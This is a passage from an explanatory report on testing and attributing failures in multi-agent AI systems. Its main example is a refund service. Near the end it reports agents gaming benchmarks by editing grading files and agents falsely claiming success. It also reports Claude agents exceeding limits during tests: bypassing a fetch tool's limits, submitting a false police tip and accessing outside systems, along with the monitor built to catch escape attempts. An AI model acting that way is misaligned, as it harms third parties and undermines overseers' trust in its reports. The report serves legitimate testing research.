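The two changes together add 35 points, but the model's share of that gain depends on the order of the changes. The new model adds 10 points if the company changes the model first and 25 if it changes the harness first. The difference of 15 points is what statisticians call an interaction, a gain that appears only when the new model runs in the new harness (95 − 70 − 70 + 60). It could arise, for example, if the new harness returned detailed error messages that only the new model could use.

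Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, measured interactions by running five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The harness effect and the interaction together explained about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best for every model and task. Gemma4-26B scored 49% in one harness and 77% in another when it had to find facts in long patient histories. The harnesses usually differed more in how often their agents answered at all than in how good the answers were.

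Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. On the coding test SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was switched to Claude Code. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports the opposite across many benchmarks, with a range between models 5.2 times as large as the range between harnesses.

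These results are compatible, because the size of each range depends on what the researchers included. Six leading models will differ less than a set that includes weak ones. A company choosing among a few leading models is in the situation that Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe. The Harbor analysis also estimates a single effect for each harness across all models, so it can't detect a harness that helps one model and hurts another.

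*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of such an interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task under three ways of prompting the agent, and by three tasks under a fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku under one of these methods, tied with Sonnet under another and came last under a third. But the differences were only one to three tasks, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

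### The step that would have saved the run

Failure attribution means finding the agent, step or component that caused a particular run to fail, which comparing whole systems doesn't show. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

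Suppose the refund company charges a fee for returns but waives it for parcels over 20 pounds. A planner agent tells a coder agent to waive the fee "for parcels over 20" and leaves out the unit. The courier records weights in kilograms, and the coder writes a program that compares those weights with 20 without asking which unit the planner meant. A customer who returns a 12-kilogram parcel (about 26 pounds) then pays a fee they don't owe.

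Correcting either step would have saved the run. The coder would have converted the weights if the planner had written "pounds", and the planner would have supplied the unit if the coder had asked. Both mistakes are therefore decisive, and the planner gets the blame only because it acted first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a failed run can contain several decisive errors, and it selects the earliest to match the benchmark's labelling rules.

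In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule, looking for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent. Under this rule, the coder is at fault in the same run if its role included checking its instructions.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that can also divide the blame, using Shapley values, which average each correction's effect over every possible order of corrections. Correcting either the planner or the coder saves the run if done first and adds nothing if done second, so each gets half the blame. The same method would credit the model and the harness with 17.5 points each of the 35 in the table. This divides the total fairly, but it doesn't show which part is easier for the company to fix.

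Some failed runs have no decisive error. Suppose a third agent had also connected the program to the wrong table of weights. Correcting any one of the three agents would still leave the customer with the wrong fee if the others behaved as before.

Chance also complicates the test. If the coder asks about missing units in 30% of runs, rerunning its step without any correction would save the run 30% of the time, so a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. To account for this, the tool in *Causal Agent Replay* samples a step again and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Many other methods don't rerun anything. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, a model reads the log and estimates which correction would have saved the run.

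### How well automated attribution works

Finding decisive errors by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for their dataset, Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or almost half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. They almost never found the right step in the longest logs, which had more than 90 steps.

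*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do much better on this dataset. The table compares its results for Claude Opus 5 with those of Chen, Wang and colleagues, who built a separate dataset of 220 failures with complete records of what each agent received.

| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
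| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps), Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 29 steps), Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues' dataset, complete records | 66% | 30% |
| The same dataset, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The 82% may overstate how well the judge can identify the agent at fault. The long logs all come from one system, in which the web-browsing agent made the most decisive errors, so a judge that usually blamed that agent would do fairly well. The scores on these logs are also multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 test cases. Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39% of them, so it beat Opus 5 by one case.

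Better records make failures easier to attribute. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. In the example with the missing unit, a log of only the coder's program doesn't show whether the planner gave a unit. When an automated investigator could also rerun parts of the system, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30% to 33%.

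Zheng and colleagues found that small models also contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and it found the right step in 48% of the short logs. With the best prompt, the model itself named the right step in only 14%. But the classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step the labellers tend to blame.

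The labels are open to dispute. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases in *DoVer* and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In one uncertain case, similar to the case of the missing unit, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. The label can identify only one of them as being at fault, although both made a mistake.

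Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore test an explanation of a failure instead of comparing it with a label. Their system edits the suspect plan or instruction, reruns the agents from that point and checks whether they succeed. These edited reruns rescued 18% to 28% of failed attempts at general research tasks and 49% of failed maths problems, though some of the rescued attempts might have succeeded on a rerun without the edit. On the research tasks, the method confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the explanations.

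### Judges that disagree, and agents that agree too much

An alternative is to ask the agents that took part what went wrong. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had each agent in a failed system review its own part, read the other agents' reports, question those agents and then vote privately on the cause. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the vote identified the agent at fault in 58% of 121 Who&When cases, compared with 31% for a single outside judge running on the same model.

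Most of the benefit came from the independent reviews, and the exchanges between agents often did harm. In a trading system with twelve agents, the vote's accuracy fell by 49 points when the agents read one another's reports before voting. Most of the reports mentioned a harmless oddity in one analyst's data, so many agents also accused that analyst, and the group then blamed the analyst instead of the real culprit. Groups in the earlier debate experiments lost right answers in much the same way.

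The single judge had a different bias, which showed in a simulated rehabilitation clinic where a doctor agent makes the first assessment and other agents build on it. When the fault involved the doctor, the judge identified it correctly in at most 2 of 60 trials with each model, and it typically blamed a later agent or found no fault. The agents' vote was right in 15 of 60. Both methods were less accurate when there were several faults at once. With DeepSeek, the vote's accuracy fell from 68% for single faults to 29% for combinations.

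Judges can also disagree about the type of failure. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same final answers, the correct answers and the same list of failure types. One system had replied that its tools couldn't determine a politician's country. One judge labelled this an empty answer, which suggests improving the search tools, while another labelled it a wrong fact, which suggests improving the fact-checking. Counts of failure types, such as those based on MAST, can therefore depend on which model does the labelling.

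About three quarters of the failures in *MAESTRO* were silent, meaning the system finished normally but returned a plausible, unusable answer. Failures that leave a signal can also be hard to recognise afterwards. For example, a system may keep producing the right answer without ever stopping, and a judge that reads the log may count the run as a success.

For these reasons, a company shouldn't rely on an automated judge to explain a single failure. Automated judges are more useful across many runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual cases, but all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

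### Would better models be enough?

Many failures blamed on the system may be weaknesses of the model. A better coder would have asked about the missing unit, and the planner's omission would have done no harm. If most failures are like this, companies could wait for better models instead of redesigning their systems.

Good evidence supports this objection. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a test that gave different models the same tools and office tasks. Accuracy rose from 58.5% with Granite 4 Small, a small model, to 92.2% with DeepSeek V3.1. Typical failures included guessing how a database was organised instead of checking, and replacing a missing item with a similar one. DeepSeek V3.1 also beat the earlier V3, which has the same architecture, so Roig credits the additional training. In the consultancy experiment described earlier, the ethics gap between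 teams and single agents nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5.

A strong model can even make up for a system that isn't working as designed. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, researchers tuned the connections in a team of agents on legal questions, then gave the team science questions. It scored 42%, slightly more than a team tuned on science (39%). But a measure of how well the agents kept to their roles fell to 22% of its value on legal questions, so the agents were probably solving the problems individually. The researchers call this illusory coordination. The result supports the objection, but it also means a good score can hide a fault that will matter on harder tasks.

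Other failures have persisted or grown as models improved. On the sepsis task described earlier, teams trailed single agents by much more with Mythos Preview than with the older Opus 4.1. In the Salesforce-led study, agents using models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 often went without documents they could have requested from a colleague.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of 16 models in a clean environment and in versions with added hazards, such as planted instructions and faulty tools. Agents falsely claimed success in 27% of clean runs and 61% of runs that combined hazards. About 19% of the failures in the combined runs appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. Some of these may be occasional failures that were absent from the single-hazard runs by chance.

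Ma, Chen and colleagues conclude from *MAESTRO* that upgrading the model doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but their data are weak evidence for this. They compared small models from 2025 or earlier, and the change closest to an ordinary upgrade, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, raised median accuracy from 71% to 81%.

Some of the progress credited to models came from the systems around them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews results on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent must plan a trip that meets many requirements. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Adding outside programs that check the plans raised the success rate to about 65%. These figures are from 2024, and current models may need such checks less. The paper also reports that success on WebArena, a test of web browsing, rose from 14% to 62% in about 18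 months. The later result used a specialised harness, so the increase doesn't show how much the models improved.

The objection is probably right about many individual failures, but less so about those caused by missing information, excessive permissions or actions taken in the wrong order. Even where a better model would help, a company still has to find out which model is better in its own system. A benchmark that gives the coder complete instructions can't test whether it would ask about a missing unit.

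### Cause and responsibility

At PocketOS, a more cautious agent, a token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would each have prevented the loss, so knowing what would have prevented a failure isn't enough to decide who was responsible. Responsibility also depends on who had a duty to prevent the harm, who had the power to do so and what they could have foreseen. If the refund company overcharges a customer, it owes them the money whether the planner or the coder made the mistake.

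Automated attribution can obscure system faults, because it can only assign a failure to causes on its list. Who&When labels each failure with an agent and a step, so its labels can't identify a missing approval step or the person who wrote the instructions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also include equipment, data feeds and people, but judges may not use the added options. In some of their trials set in a clinic, a parent pressed for more therapy sessions than the treatment plan allowed. The DeepSeek agents attributed 31 of these 50 trials correctly. Agents on two open models from OpenAI almost never blamed the parent, and got 0 and 5 right.

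People can also blame unrelated failures on a single cause. Suppose the refund service averages two serious failures a week, and the failures are independent. About one week in 19 will have five or more by chance. A company that blames such a week on its latest model update may go back to the older model for no reason.

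## How to test the whole system

A system test is meant to expose failures that a company would otherwise investigate only after something had gone wrong. The company runs the agents together with their tools, permissions and checks, in conditions close to those of deployment. It can't test every condition, so it has to decide which ones matter.

### Starting from the losses

Leveson, the engineer who distinguished safety from reliability, developed a method that helps with this choice. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* explains it under the name STPA, for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Many older methods start from parts that could break. STPA starts from the losses and works back to the decisions that could cause them, so it can also find accidents in which every part works. For the refund service, it would go roughly like this:

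1. Name the losses. The company pays money it doesn't owe, a customer doesn't get money the company owes them, or an outsider obtains customers' data.
2. Map who controls what. The manager sets the rules, the policy agent approves claims, the payments agent gives orders to the payment system, and the payment system moves the money. The analysts note which orders each can give and what information each gets back.
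3. Find the unsafe actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it when needed, takes it when it does harm, takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about and what would prevent it.

In the first refund example, the policy agent takes an unsafe action when it approves a refund for a parcel that did arrive. The company would be able to see the cause in advance on the map, which has no line from the courier to the policy agent. It could then require a courier record before any approval.

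The payments agent may also order a refund again after the first order went through. If the bank's confirmation is late, the agent may assume the refund failed and try again, which is often the right response to a missing confirmation. The payment system has to reject the second refund, just as it must when two agents refund one order. To test this, the company can delay the bank's confirmation by a minute and count the payments.

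STPA gives no probabilities, and its results are only as accurate as the map. At PocketOS, a map of the intended design would have shown no connection between the coding agent and the live database, but the agent found a token that gave it one. Analysts therefore have to map everything each agent's credentials and tools allow it to do.

### Injecting faults

Delaying the bank's confirmation is an example of fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching how the system responds. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and that marks each fault in the trace so testers can follow its effects.

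Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software bugs and office work. They removed, delayed or altered messages in three kinds of team. In a sequential team, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that decides. A flat team adds a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. In a hierarchical team, a supervisor assigns and checks the work.

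Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80% failed. Among these runs, flat teams succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for the other two arrangements. On a matched set of cases, switching to a flat team turned 19% to 27% of the failures into successes, while switching models did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

The choice of faults favours the flat team. Five of the six types in the main experiment affect the worker's message to its checker, the only message with a second route in a flat team. When a fault occurred earlier, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. The three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models) are also weaker than the best available, so a stronger model might recover from more faults.

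But even a strong model can't use missing evidence unless it gets another chance to obtain it. In 110 runs on website administration, the researchers removed the result of a tool call. The agents later received another result in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of them. All 28 runs in which they received no other result failed.

Of the failures with complete records, 21% were silent, meaning that the team carried on as usual, with no warning, and then failed. The share was 76% when a message arrived with parts missing, since an incomplete message looks normal. It was zero when the worker's evidence never arrived at all, which tends to stop the work. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was still correct, and the run failed only because the test also required the evidence. A customer who saw only the answer would therefore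 miss some of these failures, but an auditor who checked the evidence would find them.

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar contrast for single agents. It tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault. They passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed openly, but just under half of those in which it returned bad data. A company that tests only by switching off servers would learn little about how its agents handle bad data.

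Studies disagree about how well agents cope with openly failing tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected faults with a probability of 20%, and most models did almost as well as without them. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.)

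This is probably because the faults in the second study were mostly permanent. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, three attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time, but retrying doesn't help when a tool stays broken. The second study also found that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion, though the choice of agent software mattered. It tested only those two models, both from the gpt-oss family, so it can't show that better models never help.

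Fault injection can also test remedies. Zhou and colleagues tried two on a set of runs that had 106 failures. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 68% of the failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32%, and no failure was fixed by both. Fetching the evidence again worked only while an undamaged source remained. In the refund service, asking the intake agent to repeat its note would produce the same mistake, but rechecking the courier's records could correct it.

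### Eleven conditions instead of 243

The company doesn't control the other agents in the system or know which shopping assistant a customer will use, so it should test with several assistants, including a dishonest one. Faults can also coincide, so it should test combinations of factors. Five factors with three settings each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings at least once, on the assumption that most failures need only one or two unusual settings. For five factors with three settings, 11 conditions are enough:

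| | Customer's side | Order lookup | Intake agent's message | Planted text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Works | Complete | None | Quiet |
| 2 | Person | Times out | Lost | In attachment | Two claims at once |
| 3 | Lying assistant | Works | Lost | In attachment | Busy |
| 4 | Honest assistant | Old record | Complete | In attachment | Busy |
| 5 | Honest assistant | Times out | Part missing | None | Busy |
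| 6 | Honest assistant | Times out | Lost | In memory | Quiet |
| 7 | Person | Old record | Part missing | In memory | Busy |
| 8 | Honest assistant | Works | Part missing | In memory | Two claims at once |
| 9 | Lying assistant | Times out | Complete | In memory | Two claims at once |
| 10 | Lying assistant | Old record | Lost | None | Two claims at once |
| 11 | Lying assistant | Old record | Part missing | In attachment | Quiet |

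Any two settings from different columns appear together somewhere. For example, a lying assistant coincides with an old record in conditions 10 and 11.

The plan can miss failures that need three settings at once. There are 270 combinations of three settings from different columns, and each condition contains ten of them, so 11 conditions cover at most 110. Suppose a customer submits two claims for one order at the same time. The policy agent's lookup would normally show that the company has already paid, but it returns an old record. The payments agent would normally recognise the order number, but that part of the message is missing. The customer gets two refunds, and the tests would not reveal this failure because no condition in the table combines those three settings.

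One fault can also prevent another from taking effect. In condition 2, the intake agent's message never arrives, so the policy agent doesn't read any text planted in the attachment, and the condition can't test how it handles such text. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale, when 318 of their 16,200 scheduled faults never reached their target. Testers should check the trace to confirm that each fault took effect.

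The plan also leaves out anything the company didn't think to list. The planted text should include newly written attacks, and the test machines should have the same memory and time limits as the real service. The company could score the runs using the three layers from the Salesforce-led study: the state of the environment, the result, and each agent's conduct.

### How often to repeat each test

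A single run per condition would miss any failure that happens only some of the time. One measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A service that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight runs in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

When tasks differ in difficulty, testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose one refund service handles each of ten types of claim correctly 90% of the time, while another always succeeds on nine types and always fails on the tenth. Both have an average success rate of 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second service is also easier to fix, because the company can send the tenth type of claim to its staff.

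If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a failure only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A single failure in those 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

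This limit applies only to the conditions of the test, so if the company ran one claim 300 times, it has learned only about that claim. A new model version, a longer memory, an unfamiliar shopping assistant or an attacker could change the failure rate. Even a true failure rate of 1% would mean 100 mishandled claims a month for a company that receives 10,000 a month.

Combining the two plans multiplies the number of runs. Eight runs in each of the 11 conditions make 88, which most companies can manage, but a condition that passes all eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 3,300 runs for the 11 conditions and about 73,000 for all 243 combinations. A sensible compromise is to run all 11 conditions a few times and save the long series for those where a failure would do the most harm.

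### How reliable current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team included Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that safety is not a property of a model. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

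Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected the faults described above. Their 12 measures cover four things: consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. For example, they calculate the consistency of results on one task as

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

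where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Many models still gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models' confidence matched their real success rates more closely, but on GAIA it didn't become noticeably better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. In the airline tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

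The formula partly explains the consistency result. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Agents can therefore become more useful even if their consistency improves slowly. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it never falls when *p* rises. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might have changed the results. The findings about rewording and confidence don't depend on the consistency formula, so they are stronger evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide.

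To measure safety, the researchers multiply the share of runs with a violation by the violations' average severity and subtract the result from 1. They give a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a serious one a weight of 1. A service with minor violations in 4% of runs and one with serious violations in 1% of runs would both score 0.99, though a company might tolerate the first and shut down the second. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic.

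### From a test to a release

A company also has to decide which results are good enough. Singapore AISI, a government institute, published a guide to testing AI systems in July 2026, drawing on discussions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links such institutes. The guide recommends first listing the failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall. If testing reveals one of these, the company must fix it and test again. The company can judge other failures by comparing the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. In the refund service, paying a stranger's account would belong on the list of unacceptable failures, while a slow reply could be judged by comparison.

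The guide also advises testers to access the system the way its users do, keep any memory from earlier sessions, reproduce the tools faithfully and isolate the test from live systems. It mentions networks of collaborating agents but has no separate procedure for testing how they interact, so testers would have to add methods such as fault injection themselves.

The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST announced three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security tests and agents' identities. At that point it was collecting comments and had no test procedure. The work on identity could help with failures like that of Ash, the agent that accepted an impostor as its owner in a new chat channel.

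After the tests, a company can release the system in stages. The refund service might first recommend decisions while staff make the payments, then handle 100 real claims alone with a cap on payouts, and then gradually take on the rest. If 2% of claims go wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the first 100 will. If only 0.2% go wrong, the chance is 18%, so 100 claims without a failure provide little evidence about rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring a system to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a pilot to full use.

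After release, the company has to keep monitoring the system, because the models, tools and customers will all change. Singapore AISI recommends reusing the pre-release tests and agreeing in advance what should trigger a closer look. For the refund service, staff could check a random sample of paid claims against the courier's records every day. This would catch failures that raise no alarm, if they affect enough claims to show up in the sample.

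### Cost, age and transfer

System tests are expensive. If each run of the refund service cost $2 in fees, 3,300 runs would cost $6,600 and 73,000 would cost $146,000. Building a realistic copy of the courier, the bank and the customers could cost far more, as the UK AISI's months of work on Zero Energy suggest. The expense may help explain why, in a survey cited by Ma and colleagues, 75% of teams that run agents in production used no formal benchmark. These teams compared versions in use and relied on feedback from experts and users. The other 25% built their own benchmarks.

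Tests also go out of date. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, note that researchers kept using datasets for detecting computer intrusions for over a decade, although they were obsolete within two years. They recommend keeping a stable set of security tasks, so that results remain comparable, and regularly adding new ones. The refund company could keep the 11 conditions as its stable set and add new kinds of fraud as they appear.

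An agent may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could get full marks on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without solving the tasks, for example by changing the files that control the grading. They suggest planting secret values where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a value turns up in an agent's work, the testers know the score is invalid. They also propose giving agents a budget, such as $10,000, to break the test before anyone relies on it.

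Good results for one job may not carry over to another. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted messages in flat teams, 99.6% of runs failed on shopping tasks but only 3.1% failed on software bugs. When they removed part of a message, 53% of runs failed on shopping tasks and all runs failed on software bugs. A company that copied its test plan from a software team could therefore spend most of its effort on a fault that matters less for its own tasks.

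### Tests that reached real websites

The most realistic test uses live systems, but it can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed restricted data and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

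Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The sender claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, but the page described no suspect. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

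The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The department called the two-month delay unacceptable.

In another case, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form several times after being told to stop before the last step, because it expected another confirmation page. An STPA analysis of these tests could have listed "the agent submits a form on a real website" as an unsafe action. Blocking submissions outside the practice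 copy would have protected against all three mistakes.

Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some transcripts with internet access. The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious.

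Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That makes the tests safer but less like deployment, where agents use real websites. A refund company can avoid most of this conflict between safety and realism by giving its agents a copy of the payment system that isn't connected to a bank, as long as it confirms this before the first run.
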